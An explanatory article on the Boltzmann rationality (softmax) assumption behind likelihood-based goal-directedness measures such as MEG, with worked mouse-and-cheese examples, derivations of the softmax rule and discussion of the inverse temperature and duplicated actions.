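# The Boltzmann rationality assumption in likelihood-based measures of goal-directedness

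## How a goal becomes a prediction, and a prediction a score

A system is goal-directed to the extent that it acts to bring about a particular outcome. A person walking to the station is clearly goal-directed and a falling stone clearly is not, while thermostats, chess programs and language models lie somewhere in between. Goal-directedness interests people who study the risks of artificial intelligence because many of the harms they worry about would come from systems that pursue goals, and some of them have tried to measure it.

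Likelihood-based measures assess goal-directedness from a system's behaviour. The researcher supposes that the system has a certain goal, works out what a system with that goal would probably do, and compares this prediction with what the system does. The better the prediction, the higher the score. The measures take their name from the statistical term "likelihood", the probability that a hypothesis (here, that the system has the goal) gives to the observed facts. Predicting behaviour from a goal requires an assumption about how a system pursues its goal, including the mistakes it makes. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones, and a single adjustable number represents how reliably the system chooses better actions.

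### Ascribing goals by prediction

The philosophical basis for this approach is Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can predict from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. One can predict from its design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or one can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will further its desires in the light of its beliefs. Dennett claimed that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. Such a system qualifies "whatever its innards", as he later put it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988).

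A prediction of this kind can be useful without being exact. Dennett pointed out that a player in a typical chess position has a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. Someone who assumes that the player wants to win often cannot name the next move, but can rule out most of the legal ones. This amounts to giving those moves low probabilities, which can be expressed as numbers.

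A score for goal-directedness should measure how much better one predicts with the goal than without it. Dennett imagined describing a lectern as an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but he disqualified it because we already knew that and had made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

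### Why a goal alone predicts too little

Dennett's method does not specify how to arrive at a number. He wrote that one begins with the ideal of perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate", but he did not say how far or in what way to revise. He called irrationality and finite powers of inference particularly knotty problems and set them aside.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a mouse in a short corridor as its running example. The mouse starts in the middle, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then goes left or right. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance "go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, wherever it is". A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome and represents the hypothesised goal, here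 +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The *expected return* of a policy is the average total utility it obtains, which for this mouse is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

Most interesting problems involve more than one decision, and the standard formalism for them is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states (such as the mouse's possible positions in a maze), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The return is the sum of these rewards, sometimes with later ones counting for less. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the full definition.

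Grading a prediction requires two more quantities. The *log-likelihood* is the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the action the system then took, measured in *nats*. It is 0 if the action was predicted with certainty, −0.69 if its predicted probability was one half, and minus infinity if its predicted probability was 0. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a policy is. It is the average log-likelihood, with its sign reversed, for someone who knows the policy exactly. A mouse that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has 0.50, and a mouse that always goes to it has 0.

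Suppose the mouse wants the cheese. Its utility function implies that going towards the cheese is the best action, but not how often the mouse will take it. The simplest way to get a probability is to assume that the mouse is a perfect optimiser, which takes the best action with probability 1. A single wrong turn then has probability zero and a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so it rules out the goal no matter how many right turns the mouse makes. Hardly any animal, person or program would have goals by that standard.

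Predicting actions from a goal requires a *behaviour model*, an assumption that turns the goal into action probabilities. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its actions, needs one too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, and that most algorithms in the field instead use some form of noisy optimality. One form is Boltzmann rationality, or the *softmax rule*, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value). The *inverse temperature* β is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and large for one that reliably chooses the highest-value action. With any finite β, every action has some probability. Gleave and Toyer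 note that a closely related rule has the advantage of treating suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so that no record of behaviour is impossible.

*Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, had already combined the softmax rule with Dennett's intentional stance to model how people guess the goals of others. Sixteen observers watched an animated mouse run through a maze to some cheese, either directly or by way of a particular spot in the middle. After the first run, which was the same in both conditions, the observers leaned towards the simple goal of reaching the cheese. Those who then saw detours grew steadily more confident that the mouse would pass through the middle spot again. To reproduce these judgements, Baker and colleagues needed the probability of each path given each goal. They calculated it with the softmax rule, in which β controls how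 likely the mouse is to pick the most valuable action. MacDermott and colleagues use the same rule to measure to what extent a goal explains behaviour at all, whereas Baker and colleagues used it to infer which goal explains the behaviour best.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues define a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function. They call the measure they built on this definition *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

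Take the utility function and list every expected return that some policy could achieve. For the mouse these run from −1, never getting the cheese, to +1, always getting it. For each of these levels of success, pick the policy that reaches it with the greatest entropy, on the ground that this policy embodies the fewest further assumptions. Each such policy turns out to follow the softmax rule with some value of β:

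π_β(a | s) = exp(β · u(a, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(a′, s))

Here s is the situation, u(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in that situation, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. Negative values of β belong to the family too, and give a preference for the worst action. The result is a range of imagined pursuers of the same goal, from hopeless to flawless. (For sequences of decisions the family consists of *soft-optimal policies*, which follow the same rule with values that include a bonus for future randomness.)

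Next, measure how well each member of the family predicts the real system. The yardstick is the average log-likelihood of the system's actions under the prediction, which is the quantity that machine learning calls cross-entropy with its sign reversed. From it, subtract the average log-likelihood under the *uniform baseline*, the prediction that all actions are equally likely. With n actions the baseline is always log(1/n). Last, keep the member of the family that does best:

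MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

E averages over the situations and actions that the real policy produces. If only a record of behaviour is available, one can average over that record instead. MEG is thus the largest improvement over random guessing, in nats, that a predictor can achieve by knowing the goal, assuming the softmax rule, and choosing β after seeing how the system behaves.

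For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the softmax rule gives the direction of the cheese a probability of exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, about 0.69. The average log-likelihood is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For the uniform baseline, it is log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats.

Other values of β give lower gains. At β = 1 the rule predicts a success rate of 88%, and the gain falls to 0.17. At β = 2 it predicts 98% and gives the mouse's errors so little probability that the gain is −0.13, which is worse than guessing at random. As β goes to infinity, the rule predicts perfect optimisation and the gain goes to minus infinity. For a mouse that never errs, this limit is the best choice, because the prediction is certain and right, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. An error rate of one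 in five therefore lowers the mouse's score by nearly three quarters.

In this example, the mouse chooses between two directions and errs equally often whether the cheese is on the left or the right, so some β in the softmax rule reproduces its policy exactly, whatever the error rate. The rule may not exactly fit a mouse that can go wrong in several different ways, or one that errs only when the cheese is on the left.

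### The range of the score, and its zero

MEG cannot fall below 0, because the family always contains the uniform policy (β = 0), which matches the baseline. A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. No log-likelihood exceeds 0, so the score cannot exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. That maximum is log 2 = 0.69 for the mouse in the corridor, and 20 × log 4, about 27.7, for a walk of twenty steps with four directions at each. MacDermott and colleagues read the score as an amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one, and a longer walk can provide more evidence. A score of 5 may therefore be close to the maximum in one problem and far below it in another.

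A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only optimal one. Ties lower the score. If two of four actions are equally good, a pursuer who always takes one of them scores log 4 − log 2 = 0.69, compared with log 4 = 1.39 for a single best action, because the goal doesn't predict which of the two the pursuer will take. A policy also reaches the upper bound if it is the only worst one. A mouse that always flees the cheese scores log 2 = 0.69, the upper bound for two actions, with β at minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They note that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

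Dennett's lectern shows how much the baseline depends on the modeller's choices. If the modeller gives the lectern three notional actions (stay, slide left, slide right) and a utility of 1 for staying where it was, it scores log 3, the maximum. The score drops to 0 only if the modeller decides that the lectern has a single available action, because log 1 is 0. MEG compares the intentional stance with a uniformly random guess among the listed actions, rather than with what we already know about lecterns, as Dennett did.

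MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. For example, a mouse scores 0 for a utility function that depends only on whether it rains. Every policy has the same expected return under such a function, and the maximum-entropy policy with that return is the uniform one. The family of policies therefore contains only the baseline, and the gain over the baseline is 0.

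Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute what this zero means. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Its MEG for cheese is 0, but that is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so in their view the proof shows that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They also describe a mouse that collects black holes and ends up in one whichever way it goes, and doubt whether the theorem covers it, since that depends on how one models the case. If the utility is the same at every end point, the score is still 0, because the softmax rule predicts a uniform choice at every β. But they have a point about what the zero means, since a mouse may want cheese very much even if its path through a grid without cheese cannot show it. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this when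 they write that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that no such score is an objective measure, and that it indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system. Much of their case concerns other problems, such as whether a mouse's goal is this cheese or any cheese, and what happens when two mice react to each other. Dennett had anticipated the general charge. He wrote that one is free to take the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds once taken is a perfectly objective fact. That defence holds for MEG once one has fixed the policy, the situations, the utility function and the softmax rule, because the score can then be calculated. But the softmax rule adds to Dennett's stance a particular answer to the question he set aside, and real agents may not err as it assumes. *Occam's razor is insufficient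 to infer the preferences of irrational agents (2017)* notes that people deviate from rationality systematically, and that treating their repeated mistakes as noise distorts any inference. A low score might therefore mean that the system does not pursue the goal, or that it pursues the goal but errs in a pattern the softmax rule leaves out.

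## Where the softmax rule comes from and what it commits one to

We can tell these two explanations of a low score apart only if we know what the softmax rule assumes about errors. Physicists, psychologists and economists have derived the rule in four ways. All four give probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), but they start from different premises and so support different claims about the system being predicted.

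### Maximum entropy: a forecast from the return alone

Suppose a forecaster knows only what each action is worth and how much utility a system obtains on average. For example, a mouse can take one of three paths, worth 0, 1 and 2, and it averages 1.5. Many policies would produce that average. The mouse might split its choices evenly between the two better paths, or it might take the best path three times in four and the worst path otherwise. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, the forecaster should pick the policy with the greatest entropy among those that fit what the forecaster knows.

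Finding that policy is an exercise in constrained optimisation. One maximises −Σ π(a) log π(a) while holding the average utility Σ π(a) u(a) at 1.5 and the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

log π(a) = β · u(a) + constant

where β is the multiplier on the constraint that fixes the average. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the softmax rule. The exponential therefore comes from the logarithm in the definition of entropy, and no fact about mice went into it. For the three paths β is 0.83, and the probabilities are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. This policy has an entropy of 0.90 nats, compared with 0.69 for the even split and 0.56 for the mouse that takes only the best and worst paths.

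MacDermott and colleagues adopt the principle because it makes few assumptions. Gleave and Toyer mention a more concrete justification, which treats forecasting as a game. An adversary picks the true policy from all those consistent with what the forecaster knows, and the forecaster is scored by the log loss, which is the negative log-likelihood. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case expected loss. If the forecaster had predicted an even split between the two better paths, the adversary could have picked the mouse that sometimes takes the worst path, and the expected loss would have been infinite.

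The argument shows how a forecaster who knows only the return should bet. It doesn't show that the mouse errs at random, and the principle leads to a different answer when the forecaster knows more. If the forecaster also knew that the mouse never takes the worst path, the only policy consistent with that knowledge would be the even split, which no value of β produces.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same argument to people who satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. It requires a person's expected reward to come within some margin of satisfactory, then picks the distribution with the greatest entropy that meets this requirement. The result is the softmax rule, with a β that falls as the margin widens. The paper concludes that bounded rationality in this sense is equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, but the equivalence holds only between the margin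 and the forecast derived from it. Someone who always takes the first acceptable option may stay within the margin while following a policy that no β reproduces.

MEG relies on this first argument. It also uses less information than maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted it. In that method, the forecaster measures several features of the behaviour and requires the model to match the average of each. MEG constrains only the expected return.

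### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a diner orders soup twice as often as salad and the restaurant adds steak, the diner may order both less often, but under Luce's axiom soup remains twice as likely as salad. As Matějka and McKay recount in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Luce showed that anyone who satisfies the axiom behaves as if they assigned each option a number v and chose it with probability proportional to exp(v).

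Luce's numbers come out of the choices themselves. Nothing ties them to a utility function that somebody wrote down beforehand, and a measure of goal-directedness needs that tie. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, supplies it by strengthening the axiom: the ratio between the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values. Write ψ(d) for the ratio that goes with a difference d. If one unit of value makes an action three times as likely, then an action two units better must be nine times as likely, because one can get there in two steps through an action in the middle. In general

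ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, and the softmax rule follows.

The step through the intermediate action requires at least three actions. With only two, any increasing function of the difference in values satisfies the axiom, as Pitis points out. The axiom therefore doesn't single out the softmax rule for the mouse in the corridor, which can only go left or right.

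Luce wanted to model human choice, whereas Pitis also asks a different question, which is how a designed agent ought to choose. Pitis recommends the axiom partly because it lets a designer add or remove actions without readjusting the agent's preferences among the others. A result about how agents ought to choose does not establish how any existing system errs. It also does not cover all the policies in MEG's family, because Pitis requires better actions to be strictly more probable than worse ones. This excludes the uniform policy and every policy with a negative β, and MEG needs both.

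Pitis compares the softmax rule with other rules that let an agent explore, such as ε-greedy, under which the agent takes the best action except for a fixed fraction ε of the time, when it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. With ε at 0.1 and two actions, the better one has a probability of 0.95 and the worse one 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. If a third action that beats both is added, the original two become equally likely, at about 0.033 each. The rule therefore violates independence. It also violates the requirement that better actions be more probable, since it treats the second-best action exactly like the worst.

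Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent is unsure what its actions are worth, draws a guess for each from its beliefs, and takes the action with the highest guess. In Pitis's example, action a is worth 2 or 5 with equal probability, and action b is worth 0 or 4. Action a wins in three of the four equally likely pairs of guesses, so the agent chooses a three times as often as b. Adding a third action that is certainly worth 3 lowers this ratio to 2 to 1, because the third action wins when the guesses for a and b are 2 and 0, a case that a used to win.

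Softmax is the only one of the rules Pitis compares that has all the properties on the list. But a system that follows the ε-greedy rule or Thompson sampling may still be pursuing its goal. The softmax rule will generally mispredict such a system when it has more than two actions, so a score built on softmax will miss some of the regularity in its behavior.

### Noise in the values

Thompson sampling belongs to a class of models that economists call random utility models. In these models, the agent always chooses the option that looks best at the moment, and it makes mistakes because its estimates of the options' values are noisy. Whether such a model produces the softmax rule depends on the distribution of the noise.

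The noise distribution that produces the softmax rule is the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential or extreme value distribution. With Gumbel noise, the probability that an action's perceived value stays below x is exp(−exp(−β(x − u(a)))). The probability that every action's perceived value stays below x is the product of these terms, and multiplying them adds up the quantities exp(βu(a)) in the exponents. The probability that action a has the highest perceived value is then exp(βu(a)) divided by that sum, which is the softmax rule. A small β means widely spread noise.

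Matějka and McKay credit this result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, investigated the converse. When people compare options in pairs, other noise distributions also satisfy Luce's axiom, but with three options at a time only the Gumbel distribution does, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for each option. Normally distributed noise, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had assumed, violates the axiom.

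So this argument needs a reason to expect Gumbel noise in particular, and Matějka and McKay remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological one. As a possible reason, Pitis mentions that an agent that repeatedly picks the highest of several noisy estimates may end up with approximately Gumbel errors. Making the argument exact for sequences of decisions would require a justification of the noise model that does not yet exist.

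Unlike maximum entropy, the noise argument is a fairly specific claim about how a system errs. The agent considers every option and misjudges each one by a random amount, drawn independently from the same distribution for each option and each occasion. A mouse that consistently underrates the left-hand path does not fit this description, even if its judgments are otherwise noisy.

### A price on information

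The last argument is that agents make errors because avoiding them takes time and effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that must choose which way to flee from a predator. If it considered every possible path, the predator would probably eat it before it found the best one.

Ortega and Braun first derive the form of the cost of deciding. They treat deciding as narrowing down a set of possibilities, and assume that the cost depends only on the probability p of the subset that remains, that it changes monotonically with p, and that narrowing in two stages costs the same as narrowing in one. Since the probabilities of successive stages multiply while their costs add, the cost has to be a logarithm, −(1/β) log p. They motivate this with a physical example, in which pushing a single gas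 molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p.

The agent begins with a default policy p₀, which describes what it would do without any deliberation, and pays for moving away from it. It chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a) u(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

in which the second sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p lies from p₀. Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, gives a short proof that there is exactly one best policy, with p(a) proportional to p₀(a) · exp(βu(a)). Here 1/β is the price of information. When information is almost free, the agent takes the best action nearly every time, and when it is prohibitively expensive the agent falls back on its default.

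MEG's rule is the special case with a uniform default. Many real choosers have a different default. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a person deciding whether to accept an AI assistant's suggested edit. The default favours refusal more strongly for larger edits, because they are harder to check, so the person may reject an improvement. A modeller who assumed a uniform default would have to explain the refusal by a weak preference or a low β.

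Ortega and Braun observe that their formula has two interpretations. It gives the distribution with the greatest entropy for a given average utility, which is what an outside observer needs for an estimate. It also gives the distribution with the greatest average utility for a given entropy, which describes an agent doing its best with limited resources. MEG requires only the first interpretation. Treating a fitted β as a measure of how hard the mouse is thinking relies on the second, and so adds the assumption that the mouse is such an agent.

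Matějka and McKay study an agent that does not know what its actions are worth but can find out by giving up some of its payoff, in proportion to the expected number of yes-or-no questions it would have to ask. The agent chooses what to learn as well as what to do. Learning two different things that lead to the same action would be wasteful, so under the best strategy each action goes with a single state of belief. The resulting probabilities again have the form p₀ · exp(value/λ), where λ is the payoff lost per unit of information. Here the default p₀ is the agent's own average rate of choosing each action, which is determined as part of the solution rather than specified in advance. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, notes that this default usually has no closed formula and need not be unique. The ordinary softmax rule follows if the actions look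 alike to the agent before it investigates.

This account explains something the softmax rule merely assumes: errors that lose more utility are rarer, because the agent attends more closely when more is at stake. Still, the exponential form depends on measuring information with Shannon's entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other measures, and for given prior beliefs, the choice probabilities can match those of any random utility model with additive noise.

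Pitis takes the agreement among independent arguments as evidence that the softmax form is structurally important. This agreement is much weaker evidence that real systems err in this way. The noise argument gives a different rule if the noise is normally distributed, the information argument can give a different rule if information is penalized differently, and the maximum entropy argument is not about errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses several of these justifications and concludes that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and that inferring what they value will require richer models of bounded rationality.

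### Several decisions in a row

So far each agent has made one decision. When an agent makes several decisions, the value of an action depends on what the agent does next, and "softmax rule" can refer to two different policies.

Suppose a mouse at a junction can go left to a crumb worth 0.8 or right to a second junction, where one arm has cheese worth 1 and the other has nothing. Let β be 1.

In the simpler policy, each action's value is what a perfect agent could obtain after taking it. Going right is then worth 1 and going left 0.8, so under the softmax rule the mouse goes right 55% of the time.

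The soft-optimal policy, which MEG uses, works backwards from the end. At the second junction the softmax rule sends the mouse to the cheese 73% of the time, so on average it obtains 0.73 there. The entropy of that choice is 0.58 nats. The soft-optimal policy divides the entropy by β and adds it to the average, so that reaching the second junction is worth 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31. The general formula is

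V = Σ π(a) Q(a) + (1/β) · entropy of π = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the value of action a, including any such bonuses from later steps. With the right worth 1.31 and the left 0.8, the mouse goes right 63% of the time.

Even a perfect mouse could not obtain a value of 1.31. The excess comes from maximising entropy over both decisions together, since going right leaves a further choice open and so allows more randomness. It doesn't mean that the mouse prefers to be unpredictable. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process there is exactly one maximum-entropy policy for each achievable return, and that it is soft-optimal. This result doesn't justify the simpler policy when it differs from the soft-optimal one, because another policy with the same return is then more random.

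Brian Ziebart, who developed this version of the method, called this entropy causal entropy. It adds up the randomness of each choice, given only what the agent could know when making it. The randomness of a whole history also includes the randomness of the surroundings, and Gleave and Toyer explain that one should leave this part out when the surroundings are subject to chance. Otherwise the forecast would favour routes through, for example, gusty ground, merely because the wind's effect on the mouse is unpredictable.

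Pitis derives the same formula from a different concern. If the mouse treated its own future errors as an ordinary lottery, the second junction would be worth 0.73, but walling off the empty arm would raise its value to 1. The extra option would make the mouse worse off. To prevent this, Pitis separates chance, which the world imposes on an agent, from choice, which the agent controls, and adds an axiom that the probability of choosing an action may depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. In the example, removing the empty arm lowers the junction's value from 1.31 to 1, a loss of 0.31, and the mouse takes that arm with probability 1 − exp(−0.31) = 0.27. Together with the other axioms, this axiom makes the bonus exactly the entropy divided by β.

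Pitis acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, that much of the proof depends on it, and that the axioms do not explain why having a choice is valuable. On this account, whether an agent should include the bonus is a design decision. For the discounted problems Pitis studies, the return a soft-optimal policy actually obtains never falls as β rises, so the bonus doesn't stop β from representing reliability.

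In a deterministic environment, the soft-optimal policy takes each path with probability proportional to exp(β × return). The mouse has three paths, with returns of 0.8, 1 and 0, and takes them with probabilities of 37%, 46% and 17%. It goes right 63% of the time partly because two of the three paths go that way.

### Similar and duplicated actions

Counting paths like this is harmless if the paths are really different. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom goes wrong when they are not. The usual illustration is a traveller who is indifferent between a red bus and a train, and takes each half the time. The company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under Luce's axiom the traveller now takes each of the three a third of the time, so the train's share falls from a half to a third even though the new bus differs only in colour.

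*LESS is More* (2020) shows the same effect for movement. If there is one path to the left and an equally good one to the right, the softmax rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. Luce's axiom was meant for distinct options, whereas paths through space vary continuously. Pitis gives a starker example, in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the other reply about 9%.

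The effect carries over to the MEG score. For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, a modeller could keep the goal fixed and change only the list of actions, for example by treating going towards the cheese along the left wall and along the right wall as two separate actions.

| Actions that reach the cheese | Actions that miss it | Success rate of a random chooser | Best-fitting β | MEG (nats) |
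|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.35 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.04 | 0.460 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | −0.41 | 0.044 |

Duplicating the successful action cuts the score by more than three quarters, and duplicating the failing action more than doubles it. With four copies of the successful action, the mouse does no better than chance and scores 0. With nine copies, the best-fitting β is negative, as if the mouse were trying to avoid the cheese. The score doesn't depend on how the mouse divides its successes among the copies, because the softmax rule gives every copy the same probability.

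The fitted softmax rule predicts an 80% success rate in every row, so the score changes because of the uniform baseline, which predicts more success when a larger share of the listed actions succeed. If β had stayed at 0.69, the softmax predictions would also have changed, to 89% with the successful action duplicated and 67% with the failing one duplicated.

The changing scores are defensible if the extra actions are real alternatives, because a mouse moving at random would then find the cheese more often, and finding it would be weaker evidence of a goal. This defence fails when the duplicates are only an artefact of how someone described the problem. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may depend on how finely the modeller describes decisions.

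Nested logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s, is the standard repair for the similarity effect. The modeller sorts similar actions into groups called nests. Within nest k, the softmax rule applies with its own inverse temperature β_k. Each nest's overall value is (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k Q(a)), and the agent chooses among nests by a softmax rule with parameter μ. If μ equals every β_k, this is the ordinary softmax rule. If μ is smaller, similar actions compete mainly with each other. If the mouse's two successful actions share a nest, with μ = 0.69 and the nest's inverse temperature ten times as large, the predicted success rate is 81%, close to the 80% from before the duplication.

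Nested logit alone would not repair the MEG score, because the ordinary rule with a fitted β already predicted 80%. The baseline also has to change, so that a random chooser first picks a nest and then an action within it. In the second row of the table, this baseline gives each successful action a probability of one quarter and the failing action one half, and the score returns to 0.193. Ortega and Braun's formula can make the same repair more simply, by using those three probabilities as the default p₀ and measuring the gain from there.

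Either way, somebody has to decide which actions count as the same. In Matějka and McKay's model, this depends on what the agent knows beforehand. A traveller who knows that the red and blue buses always take equally long has no reason to investigate both and ignores one, so the new bus takes no passengers from the train. An observer who sees only the traveller's choices lacks that knowledge. As a practical test, Pitis suggests picking two actions and checking whether adding or removing others changes the ratio of their probabilities. For the mouse, this would mean blocking some paths and watching again, whereas MEG scores the mouse's behaviour with one fixed list of actions.

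## The temperature: fitted, fixed or averaged out

None of the four derivations of the softmax rule determines the value of β, and Pitis remarks that no set of axioms does. Scoring a system with the rule therefore requires fixing β in advance, fitting it to the system's behaviour (as MEG does), or averaging over its possible values. These procedures can give the same mouse very different scores for the same goal, partly because β is meaningful only relative to the units chosen for the utility function.

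### β and the scale of the utility function

In the softmax rule, β appears only as a multiplier of utility. Suppose one mouse gets a utility of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it, and has a β of 2. Another mouse has utilities of +2 and −2 and a β of 1. Both go to the cheese 98% of the time, so an observer cannot tell from their choices whether the first mouse is more reliable or the second wants the cheese more.

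The same holds for sequences of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying every utility by some number has the same effect on a soft-optimal policy as multiplying β by that number. The entropy bonus does not change this, because it is the entropy divided by β. If the mouse that chose between a crumb and a second junction has all its utilities doubled and its β halved, the bonus doubles too. The crumb is then worth 1.6 instead of 0.8 and reaching the second junction is worth 2.63 instead of 1.31, so the mouse still goes right 63% of the time.

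Pitis concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. Only the ratio between the reward's scale and the penalty's weight affects the result, so tuning both is redundant. *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (2017) describes the same ambiguity in psychiatric research. If a person's values and the temperature (1/β) rise in proportion, the person's choices stay the same.

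### A β fixed in advance

Utility functions rarely have a natural unit, so fixing β at 1 amounts to picking one. MacDermott and colleagues show that this choice affects measured goal-directedness when researchers put a utility function directly into the softmax rule without adjusting β, as they often do when inferring goals with neural networks. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, utilities of +1 and −1 give the direction of the cheese a probability of 88% and an average log-likelihood of −0.13. Utilities of +2 and −2 give 98% and −0.018. The mouse appears more goal-directed, although the modeller has only written the same goal in different units.

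For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, doubling the utilities has the opposite effect. It is equivalent to raising β from 1 to 2, which turns the mouse's gain over the uniform baseline from positive to negative. The unit of utility therefore matters most when comparing several candidate goals for the same system, since a goal may score highest only because its unit happens to suit the system's error rate. Inferring a goal with a fixed β carries a similar risk.

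MEG avoids this by considering every β. When the utilities double, the best β halves, the best prediction stays the same, and so does the score. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing either. The perfect mouse scores 0.69 and the 80% mouse 0.19 in any units. (MacDermott and colleagues print the 0.19 beside the two figures for the perfect mouse, which can make it look as if all three describe one animal.)

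### Finding the best β

For a single decision, the log-likelihood of action a is β · u(a) − log Σ exp(β · u(a′)). As β rises, the first term grows at the rate u(a), and the second at a rate equal to the average utility that the softmax rule itself would obtain. Averaging over the system's actions gives

d(gain)/dβ = E_π[U] − E_πβ[U]

which is the expected return of the real policy minus that of the softmax policy. If the system does better than the model, β is too low, and if it does worse, β is too high. The 80% mouse has an expected return of 0.6. The softmax policy has a return of 0.46 at β = 0.5 and 0.76 at β = 1, and the two returns match at β = log 2.

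MacDermott and colleagues show that the same formula holds for sequences of decisions and turn it into an algorithm. The algorithm starts with some β, computes the soft-optimal policy for that β, compares its return with the system's, moves β in the direction of the difference and repeats. This requires running or simulating policies other than the system's own in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough by itself.

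Any local optimum the procedure finds is also a global one, because the gain is concave in β. For a single decision, the slope of the gain falls as β rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the utility under the softmax rule, which cannot be negative. For sequences, concavity is consistent with Pitis's result that the return of a soft-optimal policy never falls as β rises.

A perfect policy has no finite best β, because its return exceeds that of the softmax policy at every finite β. The algorithm keeps raising β, but the score levels off quickly. For the perfect mouse, the gain is 0.566 at β = 1, 0.675 at β = 2 and 0.691 at β = 3, against a limit of 0.693. The fitted β is a poor measure of goal-directedness by itself because it depends on the units of the utility function and is infinite for every perfect policy, regardless of how many choices the policy makes or how hard they are.

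### Negative values

The proof of scale invariance covers negative multipliers as well as positive ones. Multiplying the utilities by −1 turns a goal of getting the cheese into a goal of avoiding it. This changes the sign of the best β but leaves every policy's MEG the same, so the mouse that always flees the cheese scores as highly as the perfect one.

MacDermott and colleagues' defence, that such consistency is unlikely to be an accident, works if the question is whether the cheese affects what the mouse does. It fits less well with their own definition, which is based on how well one can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises the utility function. One predicts the fleeing mouse's behaviour by assuming that it optimises the opposite function. *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (2025) also uses softmax policies with β below zero, and describes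 the resulting behaviour as goal-averse.

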